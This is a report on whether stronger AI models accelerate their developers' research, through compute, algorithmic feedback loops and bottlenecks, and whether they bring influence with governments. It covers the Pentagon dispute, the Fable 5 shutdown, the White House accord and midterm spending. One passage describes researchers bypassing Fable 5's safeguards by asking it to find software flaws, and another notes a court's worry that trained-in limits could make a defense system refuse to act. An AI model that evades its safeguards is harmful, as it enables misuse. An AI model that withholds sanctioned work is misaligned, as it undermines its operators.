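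Since early 2026, developers' own AI agents have also been using a growing share of the chips. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart that Willison describes shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At October's rental prices, $600 would rent nine H100s for 24 hours.

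According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use grew more than 250-fold between January and September and has exceeded monthly staff costs, excluding stock, since April. The company calculates this value at the prices it charges customers, but serving customers costs it only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so internal use probably costs much less. Still, a better model makes agents more useful, and running them may take chips away from experiments before the model reaches customers.

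### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms also increase effective compute. Brown's example for investors is an improvement that makes training four times as efficient. A developer could then train the same model with 25 units of compute instead of 100, or use all 100 to train a better model that would previously have needed 400.

Nobody observes this efficiency directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the part of AI progress that growth in training compute doesn't explain. The estimates differ widely because developers have published little about their training compute since 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main ones. Some cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, while others cover the whole training process.

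| What the estimate covers | Gain in a year | Gain in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 11 percent |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 26 percent |
| Pretraining, from a 2024 study | 3-fold | 32 percent |
| Whole process, from a 2025 study | 3.5-fold | 37 percent |
| Whole process, from a 2026 study | 10-fold | 78 percent |

Even the middle estimates of algorithmic progress are large compared with the extra compute a developer can buy quickly. On generous assumptions, a year of extra revenue from Opus 5.5 would rent Anthropic less than 10% more compute. If better algorithms triple effective compute each year, they add 10% in about a month. But most of that progress would happen anyway, so only the speedup can be attributed to a capability gain.

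The first two rows of the table also suggest that efficiency can't fully replace chips, since algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 400 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

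The real relationship is probably weaker. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep getting larger, and they might look for different ones if compute stopped growing.

A better model can also make more kinds of chips usable. Software written for one company's chips needs extensive rewriting for another's, and Brown says moving to a new type used to take dozens of engineers months. In 2026 Anthropic gave the job to Mythos, which he says had Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. Being able to use more types of chips is valuable when every supplier is short. Brown was selling shares at the time, and getting a model to run is easier than getting it to run efficiently, but if his account is right, better models can directly increase the compute a developer can use.

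### The research feedback loop

If AI helps find better algorithms, those algorithms produce a more capable AI, which can help find even better ones. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, ask when this process would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by one percent. Better algorithms affect the next round of research in two ways. They directly make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they make the AI more capable, which helps the research along. Progress accelerates by itself if:

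direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Suppose the left side is 0.7, an invented figure. When algorithms become twice as good, researchers then add about 1.6 times as much improvement each year as before. Because the algorithms they are improving are already twice as good, the percentage growth rate falls by about a fifth. If the left side were above one, the growth rate would rise.

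To compare this condition with data, the paper rearranges it into three factors:

return on research × research gain per capability point × capability points from better algorithms > 1

The return on research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, the last factor is 6.5. The middle factor would then have to be at least 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

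The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey about Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 percent per point:

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But a loop below that threshold can still add substantially to progress. At this strength, a developer that permanently increased its research effort by 10 percent would get algorithms 10 percent better, then another 5.5 percent from the AI those algorithms improved, then 3 percent, and so on, for a total of about 24 percent.

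The loop's distance from the threshold depends heavily on the estimates used. If efficiency is improving tenfold a year while research inputs triple, each point on the index has to add only about 7 percent, so the estimated 9 percent would be enough. If efficiency is improving only 1.5-fold, each point has to add about 42 percent. The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which most of the benefit came late. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points added 19 percent, well above the threshold.

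Another correction lowers the estimate. Research also needs experiments, so a fourfold gain in people's productivity produces a smaller gain in research. If salaries are about a third of the cost of developing models, as one estimate the paper cites suggests, and the other inputs stay the same, fourfold productivity raises research output only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point. On balance, "not yet" is the most likely answer, but these data cannot rule out a loop close to the threshold.

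Acceleration might also stop soon after it starts. Suppose half the cost of training goes to a component that AI is good at improving and half to one that it can't improve. Perfecting the first would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, particularly on tasks where agents can easily check their own work, such as making code run faster. They also think AI could become excellent at optimizing algorithms without improving much at other work. In that case, the developer would have more effective compute but little more to sell.

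### When research runs short of experiments

A developer could have the equivalent of a million brilliant researchers and still make slow progress if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how serious this problem is.

They estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily labor can replace compute. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing compute, for instance by choosing their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do. The table applies a model like theirs to a developer whose compute stays fixed and whose salaries start at a third of its research costs.

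| σ | Research output with 4 times the labor | With 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (labor can't replace compute) | 1.0-fold | 1.0-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 2.58 | 1.8-fold | 20-fold |

A fourfold increase in labor, like the one Anthropic's staff report, less than doubles the pace of research at any value of σ. A hundredfold increase could make research anywhere from a little faster to 20 times as fast, depending on σ. The dispute over bottlenecks therefore matters mostly for AI that can do nearly all of the research, and less for the next model or two.

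Whitfill and Wu use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first specification compares research compute per employee with the price of labor relative to compute. Compute became much cheaper over the decade, and companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, which implies that labor and compute are good substitutes.

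The second specification counts experiments near the size of a frontier model instead of raw compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models require a thousand times as much, a full-size experiment costs 100 times more. In the data, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as if they had no substitute for it. This time the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

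The second result is weaker than it looks because no company publishes its research compute year by year. Whitfill and Wu took one report that OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 was a third of its training spending, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. The fixed ratio keeps the number of frontier-size experiments constant, so the data can't show what companies do when that number changes. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap between their figures shows that outsiders know little about research compute, the most important variable.

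The first specification has better data but fails a simple check. If it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. The data cover four companies over a decade in which almost everything rose together, so they can't settle the question.

The choice strongly affects whether a software-only explosion is possible. If labor can replace compute, AI researchers could cause one, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it can't, an explosion would require discoveries to make further discoveries so much easier that human researchers alone could have started it. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

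One reply to the bottleneck objection is that AI may get more information from each experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from a test a thousandth the size of the final model, the chips needed for one full-size test can run a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant, but a better model might improve it. Another reply is that frontier experiments came to need so much compute because companies kept building larger models. A developer with a fixed number of chips might stop enlarging its models for a while, and its experiments would then stop needing more compute. Both replies are limited by the fact that some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and only a large experiment will reveal this.

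Data may be a bottleneck as well as chips. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, names both data and compute as obstacles. Much of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better training data. AI can help produce some of that data, but a rival may be able to buy similar data from the same outside suppliers.

### What the developers' own figures show

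Anthropic publishes more about AI's role in its research than most developers do. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing over 80 percent of the company's merged code and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. By September, Claude's share was above 90 percent. Business Standard reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

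The amount of code engineers write is a poor measure of research. They write more when it takes little effort, and much of the additional code may be tests, one-off tools or experiments that lead nowhere. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a better measure, the share of research and development that AI leads. Claude led 26 percent of this work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

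Claude's judgment seems to have improved too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

The overall pace has changed less. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, the safety report it published with the model in September, describes no sustained twofold acceleration. This fits the substitution table, in which quadrupling labor speeds up research by at most 1.8 times. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the staff's own impressions. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and an influential 2025 study found that AI tools made engineers less productive.

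Anthropic has a financial reason to emphasize the feedback loop. In its IPO filing, it tells investors that internal use of Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development." Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company's core business plan is to close the loop, and that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, argues that the company has shown that AI is a useful coding tool and great at some optimizations, but that human-level AI will need new ideas. His objection applies less to the claim about effective compute than to predictions of human-level AI, because optimized code gets more work out of a chip.

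At 3 to 9 percent per point, a new model that scores three points higher on the index would speed up research by roughly 9 to 30 percent. If efficiency would otherwise triple each year, the developer would have roughly 5 to 18 percent more effective compute after six months than without the new model. The upper figure relies on the staff's fourfold estimate, and both assume that faster research turns fully into faster progress. Even so, this gain is comparable to the compute a developer could rent at short notice with a successful model's revenue, and it doesn't depend on anyone having chips to spare.

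### What a rival can copy

Any developer can move chips from serving customers to research, so this gives a company an advantage only if it has more of those chips to move than its rivals. Algorithms are easier to keep secret, and Brown says that Anthropic's improvements are hard to replicate and build on one another. But if rivals' efficiency is tripling every year, a secret that saves a developer a fifth more compute than its rivals' methods is worth only about two months of their progress. The frequent changes at the top of Epoch AI's index also suggest that no developer has kept a large efficiency advantage for long. This evidence is indirect because the ranking also depends on who has just released a model and who trained with more chips.

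A developer has exclusive use of a better model for research only until it sells the model. OpenAI's spending on agents rose steeply from late July, and Willison guesses that this was when its staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers had the model for about five weeks before researchers elsewhere could use it.

Anthropic tried to keep more of this advantage in June. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. When it released Fable 5, it added hidden safeguards that would make the model less effective at building frontier AI. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It withdrew the policy after researchers objected strongly. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued that a company that wants to slow the race should let everyone except itself use its best model for AI research.

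A developer can extend its exclusive use of a model by holding it back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but then it gives up the revenue the model would have earned.

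## Whether a stronger model gives its developer more say with governments

In 2026 Anthropic had one of the world's strongest models but a very bad relationship with the US government. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in June the Commerce Department forced its best models offline. In September Anthropic's chief executive signed an accord with Trump at the White House.

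Meetings and signing ceremonies show that a developer has access to officials, not that it influences them. Developers had plenty of access in 2026, but decisions that they changed are much harder to find.

### Six channels

A developer can influence a government in at least six ways, and only some of them require the best model:

| Channel | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Officials need someone to explain what new models can do | A model near the frontier |
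| Access to the model | An agency wants to use or test it before others can | The best model for that agency's purpose |
| Dependence | Replacing a system already in use is slow and costly | Having sold a good enough model earlier |
| Lobbying and campaign money | Donations help friendly candidates and frighten others | Wealth |
| Economic weight | Officials want the company's jobs and investment | Size |
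| Public trust | Voters and officials believe what the company says | Reputation |

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described the economic channel in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that business has a "privileged position" because governments need companies to invest and hire, and voters punish governments when companies don't. Officials therefore consider what large companies want even when no one lobbies them.

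Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, found that managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters paid little attention, but lost much of that advantage once the subject became prominent. This is evidence against the claim that capability brings influence, because a startling new model makes AI more prominent and so may weaken the quiet lobbying that large companies depend on. A developer might still welcome the attention if it wants stricter rules rather than to be left alone.

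### The dispute with the Department of War

Claude has been in federal use since 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic won its first direct contract with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Their dispute began during negotiations over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons.

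In late February, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that if it kept the exceptions, the department could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. Or it could label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut the company out of defense work. Anthropic kept the exceptions. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced in a post that no military contractor could do business with the company. He added that Anthropic would go on serving the department for up to six months while the department switched to another supplier.

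On 3 March, the department issued two designations under separate laws (A&O Shearman, *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues*, 2026), so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one designation and the February orders, and on 27 August she issued a final ruling against the government. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing them. The department's memo listed the company's dealings with the press as a reason for raising its risk level, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Lin also found that the department had misunderstood how Claude works, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if the department had asked.

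On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so a "critical defense system" built on Claude might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for use against an American company that openly builds limits into its product. The ruling let the department keep excluding Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

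The quality of the model clearly mattered to the department. Hegseth would not have threatened to compel the supply of a product he could easily do without, and he wanted six months to replace it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin pointed out that the department's threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger.

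But none of this persuaded the department to accept the two exceptions. The department saw its dependence on the supplier as the problem, especially after a disagreement over whether the contract allowed it to use Claude in an overseas military operation. It preferred losing a good model to letting the supplier decide how the model could be used. A developer with a weaker model and the same two exceptions would probably have lost the contract without the threats or the lawsuits.

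Commercial success let Anthropic say no. The contract was worth at most $200 million, about 2 percent of Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 even if the department had paid all of it in one year. Hegseth's ban on dealings between Anthropic and defense contractors was far more dangerous, because many large companies do some defense work. A court protected Anthropic from that ban, and the First Amendment would protect a company with a mediocre model just as well.

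### What Mythos Preview changed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, about a month after the designations. The model's hacking skills gave a different part of the government an urgent reason to deal with the company. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the lead on Mythos, largely because cyberattacks that used it could threaten the global financial system. Officials also kept discussing with Anthropic how the government might use Mythos in sensitive work, even though government lawyers were calling the company a security risk in court. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* reports that by June the dispute showed signs of easing in parts of the government.

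This is the best evidence from 2026 that capability brings access. The president had told every agency to drop Anthropic, but within weeks the company was talking to senior officials again. It would hardly have managed that with a model no better than its rivals'. Still, the department kept its designations and later won in the appeals court. The same hacking skills also alarmed people, and unease grew in the national security agencies as Anthropic gave Mythos to more companies.

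Foreign governments also had reason to take an interest. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of Mythos for the general public, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, helped the company look for weaknesses in its safeguards. This gave British officials early knowledge of a powerful model, but they soon discovered that they had no control over whether British customers could keep using it.

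### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fable's safeguards blocked or diverted dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. Within two days, Amazon's researchers found a way around some of those safeguards and told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about something else. Nolan reports that he mentioned the flaw and the officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's best models. Other executives may have complained too, since Reuters' source describes him as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week. The government may have started the conversation, because Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely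 triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites Politico's report that officials had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if nobody leaves the country. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone.

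The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. Officials say they spent about a day asking Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily, and one, quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source close to Anthropic says that until the company received a 90-minute deadline, it had no warning that the government saw a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if the officials were counting from Jassy's call on Thursday.

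The danger is also in dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public, and the company says other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of using the same bypass. Anthropic disputes this and says nobody in the White House raised it.

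If Anthropic's description is accurate, the flaw alone was a weak reason to shut down a commercial product, since every developer's safeguards have similar gaps. But Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own model, and the government's letter gave no details that would let others judge the flaw for themselves. The earlier quarrel over military use probably made things worse, because it had left Anthropic with enemies among Trump's technology officials, who had little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

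Anthropic's own warnings probably contributed too. It had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public without strong safeguards, so a weakness in Fable's safeguards was bound to worry officials more than a similar weakness in a model whose developer had called it ordinary. Officials believed what Anthropic said about its technology, which is a kind of influence, but they used it to justify an order that Anthropic opposed.

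It took 18 days to get the order lifted. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, reportedly took over the negotiations from Amodei. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Customers began to get Fable back the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Neither Anthropic nor the government has said what changed in the software.

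Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models, came back four days before Fable. This order makes sense if officials wanted some organizations to have Mythos for defense, and it suggests that a strong model gives its developer bargaining power. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that critics of the shutdown also argued it was giving time to Chinese developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed to accept the general point when he said that clearing Fable would strengthen American leadership in AI.

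Even so, the government had more influence over developers after June than before. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, although no statute required developers to get approval before releasing a model. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. It objected to such oversight becoming the long-term default but complied, and released the model to the public about two weeks later.

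Amazon could not claim to have the best model, but a few conversations involving its chief executive, Andy Jassy, changed policy more that week than anything Anthropic said about its own product. Jassy could reach the Treasury secretary in an afternoon because Amazon is huge and sells computing to much of the government. He may not have wanted the decision he helped cause, since Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic.

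The order also affected governments that had nothing to do with the dispute. It gave Britain, which wanted good American models, a reason to rely on them less. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, responded to the shutdown by talking about technological sovereignty and pointing to a £1.1 billion public investment in AI chips, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

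### The September accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The text is one page long and asks each company to do four things:

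1. Monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and make sure they don't break into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works.
3. Hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it as well.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

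The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or test that every model must pass. It leaves the companies to work out standards in regular meetings with one another. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

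The accord contains no obvious concession that Anthropic won by having a strong model. Anthropic's June statement called for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. The accord gives the government no such power and says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (text reproduced in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Anthropic was already using outside testers before it released Fable, so the third commitment probably changed little for it. The accord would change more if it led a less careful company to hire an auditor for the first time, and Anthropic's example might then deserve some of the credit.

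Something like the accord might have happened anyway. The Biden administration negotiated voluntary safety commitments with Meta, Google, OpenAI and others in 2023, when models were far weaker. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reports that eight more companies then joined, including Adobe, IBM and Salesforce, which are not leaders in frontier AI. Presidents of both parties have liked such agreements because they can use them to show concern about AI without a fight in Congress.

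The guest list is also evidence that a company doesn't need the best model to be invited. Meta and xAI signed on the same terms as Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither could claim the best model that month, and Nvidia was included because AI developers buy its chips. A White House (2024) roundtable on AI infrastructure included a broader range of companies, with large cloud companies, data center operators and electric utilities joining AI developers to discuss permits, power and workers. The utilities attended because data centers need electricity, which gives them the kind of economic importance Lindblom had in mind.

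Culpepper would expect business to do well in company-led meetings on standards, since few voters will follow them. A developer with better safety research might shape those standards more than its rivals. But any large signatory can send experts and refuse to agree, so having a model that is a few months ahead probably matters less there than caring about the details.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

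People and companies in AI also spent money trying to elect lawmakers they favored. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support.

| Group or donor | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, for stricter rules; Anthropic and Amodei are among its funders | Over $63 million | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
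| Leading the Future, for light federal rules; Marc Andreessen and Brockman are among its funders | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance, critical of the AI industry | Over $1 million | Both candidates it opposed lost |
| Elon Musk, for Republicans | Over $445 million, about half of it in Texas | Democrats won nearly all the statewide races in Texas |

The figures for the first two groups come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which counted the results while two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided. Musk has many interests besides AI, so his total isn't a measure of AI lobbying.

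Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85 percent of their races and those backed by Public First won 59 percent, but these rates are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The worst defeat was in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham lost a seat that Republicans normally hold easily. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives a higher figure than the $4.1 million in other reports because it counts money from both Leading the Future's Republican arm and a second committee.

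The national mood makes it even harder to tell what effect the money had. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, helped by anger about data centers. That mood helped Democrats backed by Public First and hurt Republicans backed by Leading the Future. Both groups had also largely stopped backing candidates directly in most general elections by then, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

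Primaries are a better place to look for the effect of political spending, because fewer people vote and most of them know little about the candidates. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who beat a challenger from the left. The money could have decided the race only if it was close, and reports disagree about whether it was. In New York, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost even though Public First outspent Leading the Future, but other donors and issues also affected the result.

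The victory over Bores may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. It mobilized people who wanted stricter rules, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the industry's committees changed tactics in response to opposition from both parties.

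A political group can't count on the support of the candidates it backs, even if they win. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. But Jimmy Panetta of California, who had nearly $600,000 of its support, emphasizes American innovation and competitiveness, which is close to the group's position, and he might have said the same without the money.

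Campaign spending can also work by frightening lawmakers it never targets. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic, says the group doing the spending wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating technology at all. Nobody can count the bills that fear kept lawmakers from writing, but the fear is probably weaker since November, when candidates learned that voters could punish them for being too close to the AI industry.

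Stopping a bill takes much less influence than passing one, so developers that want regulation need far more political influence than developers that don't. A federal law needs majorities in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, and an opponent has to block it at only one of these stages. The 41 winners that Leading the Future backed are less than a tenth of Congress but might be enough to help stall a bill, while the ten that Public First backed are far too few to pass one.

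None of this spending required having the best model. Andreessen is a venture capitalist, and Musk was rich long before xAI existed. Anthropic's success made its people wealthy, but Public First's $63 million is about 0.05 percent of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of June. Another good model would not change what Anthropic could afford to spend on elections.

### Laws that developers backed

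Developers have supported California bills including SB 813 and AB 1405, both from 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency. Legislators proposed both bills before Mythos or GPT-5.6 existed, so the strength of those models can't explain why California considered them. Developers' support could have affected the outcome only if the bills were short of votes or faced a possible veto.

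Developers also gave up fairly little by supporting either bill. One offered them legal protection, and the other put most of its burden on auditors. When a company supports a bill like this, legislators learn that the bill won't hurt the company. They would learn more from support for a rule that heavily burdened the company, and that support would be better evidence that a developer had used its influence for the public's benefit.

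SB 53 is a stronger case. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and Anthropic endorsed it about three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, so he was worried about harming the industry, and a leading developer's support may have reassured him. But Anthropic already published such policies, and it endorsed the bill seven months before it announced Mythos Preview. If the endorsement mattered, it was because Anthropic was a credible frontier company, which it could have been even in second or third place.

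Anthropic also opposed a ban on state AI laws when Congress considered one in 2025. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, a margin so large that Anthropic would almost certainly have got the result it wanted without speaking out. Developers much larger than Anthropic was then wanted federal law to override state rules. They failed that time, but were still fighting for it at the 2026 midterms.

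Officials can agree with a developer about what its model can do and still reject what it asks for. Anthropic's biggest failures in 2026 were on the matters most directly related to its models. The Department of War refused to accept two limits on Claude, although it had used Claude and knew how good it was. Anthropic also failed to get a statutory process for blocking dangerous models, even though Mythos had led senior officials to believe the danger was real.

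### When a strong model brings trouble

A strong model can make a government want more control over its developer. The June order covered only Anthropic's two strongest models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls, which other developers now have to plan for. If they have to check the nationality of every user of their best models, a capability gain could make a model harder to sell.

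Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act went further in one respect, because using the Act would have forced Anthropic to supply a product on the government's terms. For a developer that wants to decide how people use its model, this would have had some of the same effect as nationalization, although the shareholders would still have owned the company. The government is likely to make such a threat only against a developer whose model it badly wants.

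Talk of public ownership has been much vaguer. Puresource News, an anonymous site, reports that Trump had expressed interest in discussing government equity stakes with the heads of AI companies. A minority stake could give the government anything from a share of the profits to a say in which models a company releases. The evidence is thin, and although developers should think about the possibility of nationalization, nothing suggests that it was close in 2026.

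Congress is more likely to investigate technology companies now that Democrats control it. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would have to plant new forests to replace the paper used for his party's subpoenas. He was talking about the whole industry, as were many of the candidates who won. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote major state AI laws, won House seats, and others won by campaigning against data centers. Mythos may have helped these candidates by making the dangers of AI more believable, but voters worried about electricity or jobs have no reason to care which company has the highest benchmark score.

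Critics have also used the developers' warnings against them. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won re-election decisively, attacked technology leaders for building bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos can thus help persuade voters both that AI is dangerous and that the people building it should not decide what happens to it.

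## How fast public opinion and law respond

Officials can take anywhere from hours to most of a decade to act on public alarm about AI. The table shows how many months passed between each of seven events and each stage of the official response, with separate rows for three governments' responses to ChatGPT. It treats a duty as in force once a company can break the law by ignoring it.

| Event | First official statement | First executive act | Signed law | Duty in force |
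|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poisonous medicine kills over 100 Americans (autumn 1937) | Under 1 | Under 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Sputnik (October 1957) | Under 1 | 1 | 10 | 12, when NASA opened |
| Lehman Brothers fails (September 2008) | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 for the bank rescue, 22 for new bank rules | 82 for one major rule |
| ChatGPT (November 2022), United States | 4 | 11 | No federal law on frontier models after 48 | 14, by executive order, later revoked |
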